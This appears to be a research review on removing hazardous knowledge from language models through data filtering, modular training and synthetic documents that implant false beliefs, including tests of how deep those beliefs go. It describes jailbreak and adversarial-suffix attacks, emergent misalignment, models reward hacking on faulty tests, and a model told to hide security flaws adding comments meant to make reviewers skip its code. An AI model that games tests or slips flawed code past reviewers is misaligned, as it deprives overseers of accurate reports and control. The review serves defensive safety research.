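Another way to cope with imperfect labels is to keep the hazardous text in the corpus but control where the model stores what it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a model's parameters for a target subject. When the model trained on text labelled as covering that subject, their method updated only the reserved parameters. Removing those parameters after training should remove most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

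Shilov and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. They compared it with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Their method gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than either filter did. It was also more robust to labelling errors. Biology text that had not been labelled as biology still mostly changed the reserved parameters, apparently because these had already specialised in the subject.

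*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The models had a shared core and a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When a model trained on virology text, the virology module always learned from it, but the core learned from it only half the time. Switching off a module after training removed most of what the model had learned about that module's subject.

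Roland and colleagues wanted to offer different users different sets of abilities. Filtering required training a separate model for each of the five sets they compared. Their method produced all five from one training run and nearly matched filtering in what it removed and what it kept.

When only half the training data had labels, the modular method removed more knowledge than filtering did. Roland and colleagues measured how much each model retained by finding the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict text in the removed subjects equally well. That fraction was 0.85 after filtering and 0.60 with modules. Even perfect removal would not bring it to zero, because general language skill helps a model predict any text. A filter leaves unlabelled virology in the training data, so the whole model learns from it. In the modular model, most of that learning seems to go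 into the virology module.

A developer who releases a single open-weight model gains nothing from producing five versions, but could use the same approach to keep a full version in-house and delete the hazardous modules from the public one. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting modules before release, but have not tested how well the separation holds when a developer fine-tunes the model into an assistant. They also measured how well models predict text rather than how well they answer questions.

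Filtering became more effective as models grew, both in these experiments, which went up to five billion parameters, and in Rathi and Radford's. The trend may not hold for frontier models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses.

### Where filtering works, and what developers disclose

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics, which is a problem for developers who want to remove as little as possible. No one has yet established which training texts produce which abilities (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026), so developers have to filter by subject and accept that they will remove some text unnecessarily. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that it is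 difficult to cover the many languages on the web. *Deep Ignorance* did not test this problem because its pretraining corpus was in English.

Filtering is now a recognised part of industry practice. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, includes it among common ways to limit what a model can do. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists it as one of five current types of safeguard. Rathi and Radford wrote that most frontier developers do at least basic filtering, and cited documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

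Developers had published much less about how they filter. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several, including OpenAI in its documentation for gpt-oss, had mentioned removing harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they measured the effect. O'Brien and colleagues blame competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits for this secrecy.

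Filters don't always work. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 research in which one implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they suspect that success depends on the details of the method. A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks hazardous knowledge, unless the developer also reports what the filter removed and how the model compares with an unfiltered one.

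## Writing documents that teach a false fact

Filtering only removes text, whereas synthetic document training also replaces it with a false account of the subject. The developer has to choose that account and find a way to make the model learn it. An early attempt to replace a model's knowledge used a harmless subject, the Harry Potter novels.

### Replacing Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make an already trained model forget the Harry Potter novels by teaching it to continue passages from them with generic text. They used the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. This extra training took about one processor-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the model's pretraining.

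To remove the novels from the model's knowledge, Eldan and Russinovich needed a replacement for each word, ideally the one the model would have predicted if it had not been trained on the novels. They saw two problems with only training the model to make each correct next word less probable. Most words in a novel depend on ordinary English, so penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mainly damage the model's handling of the phrase "my name is". And if training made "Ron" less probable as the name of Harry's best friend, the model would switch to "Hermione", which also comes from the books.

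They estimated these replacements in two ways and combined the results. First, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the text and recorded what the original model predicted at each point. Second, they trained another copy of the model further on the novels, which made it even more inclined to produce Harry Potter material. If a word scored higher in this copy, it probably had a connection to the books. The combined score for each candidate word was

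score = *t* − 5 × max(0, *r* − *t*)

where *t* is the word's score from the original model on the rewritten passage and *r* is its score from the further-trained copy on the original passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Ron" has *t* = 2 and *r* = 8, while "his" has *t* = 5 and *r* = 4. "Ron" ends up at −28 and "his" stays at 5, so "his" becomes the replacement. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original model to predict the replacements when it read the unaltered novels.

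After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero. A score for familiarity with the books, based on the model's completions of 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on seven general benchmarks dropped by less than three percentage points each. The model still leaked knowledge of the books in a few cases, such as listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools.

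Other researchers soon found more. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, put ten informal queries to the released model, and two answers named Harry Potter, although they credited the books to the wrong authors. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model more systematically. It still scored well below the original on familiarity, even in Spanish and Russian, but it answered Harry Potter trivia about as well as the original did. On easy questions, a simple classifier could read the right answer from its internal activations as accurately as from the original's. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the novels' text, brought its familiarity score close to the original's. The model had also become less familiar with some related subjects, including English mythology.

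Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score favoured the method, because a model needs the books' special vocabulary to score highly and the training had taught it to avoid that vocabulary. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) later found the same weakness. Overwritten knowledge of the books could still leak, and it leaked more in the larger models tested. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) still describes editing a model's knowledge as a largely unsolved problem.

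Eldan and Russinovich themselves doubted that their method would transfer to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas. This limitation is serious for hazardous knowledge because much of the danger lies in how the steps of a procedure fit together, and swapping names doesn't change that. The method also didn't teach the model a consistent alternative. In one completion Harry Potter was a British actor, and in another his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon.

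### From a false claim to 40,000 documents

For Anthropic's proof of concept, *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), Wang, Griffin and colleagues instead wrote documents from scratch, all consistent with one false account. They adapted a procedure from earlier experiments that had used such documents to give models false beliefs for research purposes.

One test case in the study was bad advice on baking cakes. In the false account, bakers preheat the oven to 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C) and use frozen butter instead of room-temperature butter. These two tips come from the study, but the other details in the example below are invented to show what each step produces.

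The process starts with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, which Wang and colleagues call a universe context. For the cake advice, it might explain that high heat sets the batter before the frozen butter can melt, and that cookery schools have taught this for decades. Slocum and colleagues, who later used much the same pipeline, wrote several paragraphs for each claim, including supporting evidence and likely consequences. The claim alone leaves too many questions open. If gravity were weaker at a distance than physicists think, the documents would need to agree on whether a year still lasted 365 days.

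The next step reduces the description to key facts, which are short statements such as "Bakers preheat the oven to 450°F" and "Butter should go into the batter frozen". The remaining steps run separately for each statement so that none is neglected.

**Document types.** A language model lists the kinds of online text where the statement might naturally appear. For the oven temperature, these could include recipe blogs, appliance manuals, cookery-school handouts and forum threads about failed sponge cakes.

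**Document ideas.** The language model then turns each document type into several specific plans. One plan for a newspaper column might have a pastry chef reply to a reader whose cake collapsed because the butter had softened. Another might compare the electricity bills of two bakeries.

**Drafts.** The language model writes several documents for each plan. Ten key facts, with 50 document types per fact, 20 ideas per type and four drafts per idea, would give 40,000 documents. Many of these would mention the oven temperature only in passing, as ordinary web pages do.

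**Revision.** The language model criticises and rewrites each draft. This removes leftover placeholders, such as a blank where a name should be, and passages that state the truth by mistake. The model can easily make this mistake because it has learned how people really bake cakes, and it might put 350°F in a false recipe.

**Training.** Finally, the developer trains the target model to predict each token of the documents, as in pretraining. Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents, using each one once. Their main target was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model already trained as an assistant. When the model later recommended a 450°F oven to a user, it was applying in conversation a claim it had learned from other kinds of text.

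Slocum and colleagues changed the last step by mixing their 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and putting a fixed marker at the start of each synthetic one. Without these measures, the model brought up the implanted claim too often when answering unrelated questions.

The same steps would work for a hazardous subject, with a false procedure in place of the false recipe, but the result would be harder to test. Wang and colleagues wrote their descriptions in pairs, one false and one true, and generated test questions from both. The true description of a dangerous procedure would itself be hazardous, so a developer would have to handle it securely or test with proxy knowledge.

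### What makes the documents effective

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that revision substantially strengthened the implanted beliefs and, for some claims, determined whether the model believed them at all. On 20 June 2025 they added a correction. A bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so the drafts were unusually poor and sometimes contradicted the false account, and revision had been repairing them. With the bug fixed, revision gave a more modest benefit, and the study's other results did not change. A developer with a limited budget should therefore first make sure that the model has the full universe context when it writes each draft, and treat revision as a useful extra.

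The bug still provided some evidence that consistency matters. Language models rated the revised documents as more consistent with the false account than the drafts but less realistic, yet the revised documents worked better. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on a million tokens of reworded universe context instead of documents. On their strictest test of belief, it did about as well as a model trained on a million tokens of revised documents.

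The documents still need to be varied. Slocum and colleagues also compared varied documents with paraphrases of the universe context, and found that variety was a main reason why models applied a false claim to tasks only indirectly related to it. This matters for a defence because an attacker can seek a procedure through many different questions and may never ask for it by name.

Wang and colleagues trained models on between 10,000 and 80,000 documents, and more documents produced stronger belief in every model they tried. With Llama 3.3 70B, extra passes through the documents also strengthened belief, and so did updating all the weights instead of training a small set of added ones. Using machine-written text doesn't seem to weaken the effect much. When the researchers taught models about real news events, synthetic documents worked about as well as genuine articles with the same total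 number of tokens.

An alternative that takes much less work is to put the false description in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. This worked at least as well as training for plausible claims but much worse for implausible ones. It would be useless for an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can delete the prompt.

### Which false claims models accept

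How readily a model accepts a false claim depends mainly on how strongly the claim contradicts the model's existing knowledge. Wang and colleagues sorted their claims into three classes on this basis, and Slocum and colleagues added a fourth for technical falsehoods that sound plausible.

| Class of claim | Example of a false claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
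| Event before the training data ends | Twelve nations bid to host the 2034 football World Cup | Reports that Saudi Arabia was the only bidder |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough chemistry to find the error on inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic physics, repeated in a great many texts |

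Wang and colleagues tested claims from their three classes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model R1. In every class, training made the models more likely to give the false answer to both multiple-choice and open questions. Training was less effective on the strictest test, which showed the model both the true and false accounts and asked it to reason about which was true. On that test, belief in the false claims was highest for recent events, lower for earlier ones and lowest for egregious falsehoods.

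A model trained on a false fact can use it in one setting and reject it in another. Under Newton's inverse-square law of gravity, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to a quarter. Under a false inverse-cube law, it would cut the force to an eighth. After training on documents that stated the false law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it to solve physics problems, but it chose the inverse-square law when the researchers showed it both and asked which was real. Slocum and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 3.3 70B, which used the false law in calculations but could identify it as an error when they asked the model to criticise a text containing it.

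The egregious class includes claims as different as the cake advice, an invented dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the idea that the answer to a sum depends on where in the world someone works it out. An average for the whole class is therefore weak evidence of how a particular false procedure would fare.

The results for recent events look better than they should. Wang and colleagues chose surprising news stories, so the false version was often more believable, and untrained models sometimes preferred it too. The published scores also leave out refusals to answer open questions about events in the first two classes. Trained models refused about 20% of the time and untrained models about 50%, usually on the grounds that the event was too recent for them to know about.

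Wang and colleagues found no sign that more capable models resist false claims more strongly. They taught the egregious falsehoods to Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and overall belief stayed roughly constant. In a series of GPT models and another series that differed only in size, scores on the two tests that set the true claim against the false one stayed flat or rose. But all the named models are far behind those of late 2026, and the researchers warned that more advanced models might recover the truth because they understand the world better or know about the technique.

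These results favour defences built on falsehoods that fit what the model already knows. A false laboratory procedure would probably belong with the subtle technical claims, since a model that knew enough science could find the error. Filtering should make such a procedure easier to implant by removing the text that most directly contradicts it. But the filtered model would still know general chemistry and biology, which a crude falsehood might contradict.

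### Anthropic's test on hazardous subjects

Wang and colleagues tried the method as a form of unlearning by training Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about four subjects: a poison, an illegal drug, an improvised incendiary weapon and breaking into a high-security biological laboratory. They used the same pipeline and its standard set of 40,000 documents. The model's original training data had not been filtered, so it may already have learned accurate information that contradicted the false documents.

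The trained models refused when the researchers asked directly for help with these subjects. To see what the models would say if they didn't refuse, the researchers used a many-shot jailbreak, a very long prompt that weakens a model's refusals with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Their prompt contained 400 examples, and the trained models almost always responded to it with the false information instead of the true.

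An adversarial suffix attack produced an even clearer result, but it is harder to interpret. After 250 optimisation steps, the attack got past the trained models' refusals, and all the harmful information they then gave was false. The same attack failed against the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, so there were no answers from an undefended model to compare with. The training also seems to have made the refusals easier to break, and a standard safety score fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90. This would be a real drawback for a developer who relies on both refusals and false answers.

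The trained models scored roughly the same as the original on general benchmarks, and those trained on false information about the poison and the drug did no worse at college chemistry. The chemistry result is encouraging because chemistry is the harmless subject most likely to suffer, but Wang and colleagues called their check on neighbouring subjects preliminary.

In one published answer, the model recommended a jar of orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint leaves for the incendiary weapon. The answer is harmless, but almost anyone would recognise it as nonsense and look elsewhere. It shows that false documents can displace a true answer, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether such documents could mislead people for long enough to waste their time and materials. They raised the possibility that malicious users might draw out the truth by comparing several of the model's answers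 or in some other way.

Their advice on openness could make such checking more likely. They recommended that developers who use the method in a widely deployed model tell both the public and the model, without necessarily revealing the false claims. One reason was that models might otherwise learn to distrust what people tell them. But a public announcement would also warn attackers not to rely on the model's answers about dangerous subjects.

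The experiment also did not include tools, such as web search, or long tasks, in which an agent that repeatedly finds contradictory evidence might gradually abandon the false account. Wang and colleagues listed both as open problems.

For open-weight models, the most important attack left untested is retraining. The attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, used only prompts. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a little fine-tuning can undo many unlearning methods, and suggested testing their own method against it in future work. Slocum and colleagues did not run such a test either, because they studied the depth of implanted beliefs rather than attackers' attempts to extract the truth.

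In their closest test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with implanted beliefs on worked mathematics problems, which did not weaken the beliefs. This suggests that a false claim can survive ordinary fine-tuning by a well-meaning user. It is weak evidence about fine-tuning by an attacker, because mathematics problems do not contradict the false claim.

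## Checking whether the model believes the documents

A model can repeat a falsehood without relying on it. After training on documents that say cakes should be baked at 450°F, a model may give that temperature when asked, yet write oven software that defaults to 350°F. For the defence to work, the model must rely on the false account. An attacker may approach a procedure indirectly, ask about its consequences or dispute an answer that looks wrong, and the model might reveal the correct information in any of these cases.

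Direct questions can't distinguish belief from acting. Slocum and colleagues showed this by prompting an ordinary model to pretend that a false account was true. The model scored well on open questions and on choosing between a true and a false statement, but its score fell when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. A developer who ran only the first two tests would have wrongly concluded that the model believed the account.

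### Four behavioural tests

Wang and colleagues used four tests, which differ in whether the model sees the true account beside the false one and whether it can reason before answering. On every test, a high score means agreement with the false account.

| Test | What the model receives | Sees the true account | Can reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | A question with four options, one of which fits the false account | Not always | No |
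| MCQ Distinguish | A question with one true and one false option | Yes | No |
| Open-Ended Belief | An open question, with another model judging which account the answer fits | No | Yes |
| Generative Distinguish | Full descriptions of both accounts and a request to work out which is likelier | Yes | Yes |

MCQ Knowledge gives the weakest evidence, since untrained models use hints in the wording to score above the 25% expected from guessing. Generative Distinguish is the strictest of the four.

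The tests can give conflicting results for the same fact. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues taught a model that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When they then instructed the model to hide security flaws in its code, it sometimes added these comments, as it would if it expected them to work. However, its Generative Distinguish score for the claim was close to zero, so the model rejected the claim when it could compare it with the truth. Similarly, a model used the false law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it in a direct comparison.

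The two tests that allow reasoning correspond to different attackers. Open-Ended Belief resembles an attack by someone who has no other source and asks the model for a procedure. Generative Distinguish is closer to an attack by someone who has found an account that conflicts with the false one and wants the model to choose between the two accounts. A falsehood that passes only Open-Ended Belief might still mislead the first attacker, so averaging the four scores would hide useful information.

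Wang and colleagues also tested whether prompts could change the beliefs. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles lowered its Generative Distinguish score only slightly. Putting the full true account in the system prompt reversed its choices on MCQ Distinguish but had a much smaller effect on the two tests with free-form answers. A model may therefore keep giving false answers even after a user has supplied the correct information.

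### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues extended these tests to measure belief depth, or how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts covered the four plausibility classes described in the previous section, from recent events to egregious falsehoods. For comparison, they also tried the best of 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the weights that link one concept to another.

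To measure generality, the researchers set tasks in which the false fact mattered but the question did not state it. For the false cake-baking advice, they had the model write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens should wear out sooner. Models trained on synthetic documents and prompted models usually gave answers that fitted the falsehood, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Egregious falsehoods carried over less reliably to practical tasks. The published rates leave out answers that the judging model classified as ambiguous, so they may overstate how often a falsehood shaped an answer.

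Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would keep a false claim when it was challenged. They told the models to distrust their training, had them look for errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and in debates they often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented account. The exceptions were again concentrated among the egregious falsehoods.

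Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied how much it wrote before it answered. Its belief in the facts stayed about the same up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which it mainly repeated itself. It switched positions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, the reasoning mentioned 350°F as common advice, but the model still chose 450°F. These results are reassuring about short exchanges but are weak evidence about long agentic tasks. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that reasoning training had not rewarded models for questioning their own beliefs, which later training might do.

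In the third part of the study, the researchers examined the model's internal activations using a truth probe, a simple classifier that predicts from them whether the model represents a statement as true. They trained the probe on ordinary general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. For most classes of fact, it labelled the false version true and the true version false. But it gave similar results for prompted models, which had abandoned their falsehoods under pressure, so passing an ordinary truth probe is weak evidence of belief.

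A stricter probe gave a less favourable result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before then. It identified most of the other falsehoods, including technical ones that had held up well in conversation and most resemble a false laboratory procedure.

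A probe can detect an implanted false claim even if the model believes it. Because true facts were also implanted, the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic text, but other clues remained. The false documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on features connected with hypothetical situations and with how normal a statement seemed. A developer could remove some of these clues by telling the model that writes the documents not to present the false claim as a surprising discovery.

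The study by Slocum and colleagues also offers a way to choose falsehoods before generating documents. The probability that an untrained model gave to the false option on MCQ Distinguish accounted for about 60% of the variation in later belief on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from one to ten predicted much less. Choosing this way saves little money on any single claim, since a set of 40,000 documents cost about $80 to write with Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a defence might need hundreds of claims and a separate check of each.

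### Documents that announce their own falsity

Capable models might notice that the documents are fake and ignore them. Slocum and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a statement to the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the statement also listed which parts were untrue. These warnings weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked models directly about such documents, the models easily recognised that they were untrustworthy. The models either failed to apply this judgement during training or absorbed the claims anyway.

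The model did not come to believe the false account when the researchers trained it on conversations in which a system prompt gave that account and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model played a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document was less effective, but it still prevented belief in egregious falsehoods.

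A label that warns human readers that a claim is false may not stop a model from learning the claim, so a corpus of debunked procedures could teach a model those procedures. A developer who wants a model to learn falsehoods could therefore publish a corpus with its false documents marked for human readers, and it might still have most of its intended effect, provided the claims were plausible.

### A stricter test

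Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the study by Wang and colleagues, doubts that behavioural tests would be trustworthy for powerful models that understand their situation. Such a model might recognise a test and give the answers its developers wanted. He proposed a test that uses training to give the model a reason to reveal what it can distinguish:

1. Teach the model 100 false facts.
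2. Fine-tune it to tell true from false, using 50 of those facts.
3. Test whether it can now identify the other 50 as false.

The model must be tested on the 50 held-out facts because it could succeed on the 50 used in fine-tuning by memorising the corrections. It has no corrections to memorise for the held-out facts, so success on them means that it still represents implanted falsehoods differently from genuine knowledge, and that a little training can teach it to use the difference. A method passes if the model does no better than guessing on the held-out facts.

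Passing this test would be stronger evidence than any result from prompting, because a failed prompt may only show that the researcher chose the wrong words or that the model did not try. Roger argues that this kind of training needs few examples to make a model really try. Wang and colleagues listed a similar test as future work.

No published method appears to have passed Roger's test. Roger expected the models in the Anthropic study to fail it, as models taught false facts had in his earlier work on unlearning. The strict probe used by Slocum and colleagues is the nearest published equivalent, but it is more lenient because it only reads one layer of the model's activations and doesn't retrain the model. If this probe can pick out a falsehood, retraining presumably could too. The recent events that the probe didn't pick out as false may or may not pass Roger's test.

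Failing the test would matter less for a model whose training data was well filtered, because it would have little true hazardous knowledge to reveal. The false documents would not mislead an attacker, so they would add little protection beyond the filtering, but the attacker still could not get the hazardous knowledge from the model.

### Effects on the rest of the model

Training a model to state things it still disbelieves can make it behave worse on unrelated subjects. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning on harmful material in one field, such as bad medical advice, could lead to harmful answers in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) produced the effect with false but harmless material. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels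 of wrongness. A mild error might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training errors were mathematical, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst.

Their next experiment is closer to synthetic document training. They took 12 recent events that the model already knew about and wrote two sets of questions and answers for each, both asserting the same false outcome. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they first gave it a coherent story in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the target model saw only the questions and answers. The coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

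A truth probe suggested that the misalignment came from a conflict between what the model represented as true and what it stated. The more strongly a model still represented the true outcome after training, the more misaligned its answers were, with a correlation of 0.96 across events for the version without a story. The coherent version usually left the model representing the false outcome as true, which reduced the conflict.

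This favours the usual practice of basing synthetic documents on a detailed and consistent false world. It also gives a reason to filter the training data first, since the documents would contradict little in a model that never learned the truth. Both points are extrapolations, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test synthetic documents or falsehoods about subjects the model knew nothing about. Their results do show that screening the documents for harmful content would not be enough. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any set of false answers, and neither it nor the other screening methods they tried could identify which version would do more damage. A developer would have to test the trained model for misbehaviour well outside the subject of the documents.

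Even a belief that passes the behavioural tests may not influence what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn this can become misaligned more broadly. An instruction during training that presents the hacking as acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment, so Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same idea beforehand through documents. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The documents totalled 200 million tokens, about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for each fact.

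The documents worked, according to tests of belief depth. The model described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. Jose and Stastny then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. If it had relied on the new belief, learning to cheat should not have made it misaligned, but it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its training runs ended with combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across ten measures, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Putting the idea in the prompt during training, instead of using documents, kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

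The documents also helped the model cheat sooner. Jose and Stastny attribute this partly to the documents' approving tone and partly to the facts about hacking they contained. A model trained on false documents about a hazardous subject might likewise learn some real facts about it.

In a separate experiment, documents did steer later learning when they linked reward hacking to ethical positions that the model had not previously connected with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method can create new associations but has unpredictable effects when it has to override old ones. If so, that is another reason to filter first. The experiment tested one model's attitude to cheating, so it is only indirect evidence about false laboratory procedures. But it shows that the standard belief tests can fail to predict how a model will respond to later training.

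### Whether developers should deceive their models

When Anthropic published the method in April 2025, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit called it a broadly bad idea. He argued that deliberately misleading models would create an adversarial relationship with them, make them more paranoid and distressed, and produce brittle beliefs. Sam Marks, a senior author of both belief studies, replied to each objection.

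On brittleness, Kulveit compared the models to party members in Soviet Russia, who learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them on suitable occasions without necessarily believing them. Marks answered that the assistant had adopted the documents' claims even though the documents resembled web pages, not lines for an assistant to recite. When the researchers told a model about the technique and asked for the truth, it still gave the false answers. Kulveit pointed out that models trained to say they have no goals can sometimes reason their way to doubting it, and he expected this to become easier as models got better at reflection. They agreed that settling the question would require experiments.

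Slocum and colleagues found that models' implanted beliefs in plausible falsehoods withstood considerable pressure. However, when asked whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, a model often named the implanted one. The model may still have believed the claim. When asked to identify something they had recently learned, models mentioned the implanted fact about as often whether the question described it as true or false. The documents seem to have made the subject unusually prominent in the model, which could help an attacker find the false claims even if the model believes them.

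Marks accepted the objections about conflict and distress for widely deployed models, but thought disclosure would remove most of the harm. He imagined a virology lecturer who tells students on the first day that the course contains some false information, to hinder anyone planning to make a weapon. He thought most people would not feel especially wronged or stop trusting the lecturer on other matters. Kulveit was less reassured. He argued that lies in web text are unavoidable, but developers choose fine-tuning data with care, and it is one of the closest things a model has to direct instruction. Telling a model that this data contains deliberate lies might teach it to distrust everything it learns from fine-tuning.

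Marks asked in return whether Kulveit would object as strongly to the same documents in pretraining, and whether trust would suffer if the developer said the only falsehoods were in some virology textbooks. Both questions bear on the defence in *Deep Ignorance*, which mixed false documents about one subject into the annealing data. Kulveit's argument suggests he might object less to false documents in annealing data than in fine-tuning, although annealing data is also carefully chosen.

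They also disagreed about research models. Marks considered it more acceptable to deceive these models without disclosure, because fewer copies run and developers have less need for the models to trust them. Kulveit replied that experiments are most informative when they resemble real use, so a deployed model may be unable to tell whether it is in an experiment, and distrust could spread from experiments to real use. Marks conceded that he was uncertain about this. A developer who releases weights can't rely on the distinction between research and deployed models, since anyone can run any number of copies for any purpose.

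Wang and colleagues add that current models often express discomfort when asked about being taught false information. They leave open whether models have preferences that deserve moral weight and recommend caution about using the method outside research.

Telling a model about the method does not seem to make the method less effective, at least with the models tested so far. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's description of the technique before giving it the false documents. They also put the description in the system prompt of other models that they had already trained on false documents. Neither step reduced belief in the false facts. These results make secrecy towards the model harder to justify on practical grounds, but they don't answer Kulveit's concern, because the researchers did not measure whether the models came to trust people less.

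### Legitimate users who receive false answers

Students, doctors, vaccine researchers and safety officers are among the people most likely to ask about a hazardous subject for good reasons. If the model refuses or says it doesn't know, they can look elsewhere, but a confident false answer gives them no reason to, and it could lead someone to mishandle a dangerous material or waste weeks of laboratory work.

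The properties that make an implanted belief useful as a defence increase this risk. A belief that resists challenge may lead the model to argue with a user who spots a mistake, and one that generalises may appear in answers to people who never asked about the subject. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked for advice on redesigning a master's degree in finance, the model recommended courses in neuroscience and cited invented brain scans from Stanford University in support. Other models brought up a false account of a drug for motor neurone disease when asked only how regulators assess treatments for rare conditions. Including ordinary web text and markers in the training data reduced such intrusions but did not eliminate them.

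The documents may also change what the model believes about neighbouring subjects. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with three billion parameters changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones that should have stayed the same. An eight-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable, but the falsehood did not always spread to related ones. Anthropic's check on college chemistry was too limited to show how often neighbouring knowledge changes. To find out, a developer would need to collect questions from people who work in neighbouring subjects, put them to both the trained model and a model whose training data was only filtered, and count how many more false answers the trained model gives.

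Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to credit the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and found no difference in how strongly the model believed the claims. Developers can therefore leave real scientists, universities and health agencies out of false documents, which makes the model less likely to attribute invented findings to sources that its users trust.

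## Attacks through prompts and internal activations

Someone who wants hazardous knowledge will question the model, argue with its answers, and also search for an input that draws out any such knowledge the model has. Few-shot, adversarial suffix and latent-space attacks are ways to run that search without changing the model's weights.

### Three ways to search

A few-shot attack needs the least access. The attacker types some questions with their correct answers, followed by the question of interest, so the attack also works on a closed model behind a company's website. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used 16 question-and-answer pairs held out of the test. The examples show the model what kind of answer the attacker wants, which is especially useful with models like theirs that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. If the score rises a lot, the model may well have had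 knowledge that the plain question did not bring out. But the score may fail to rise simply because the attacker picked unhelpful examples.

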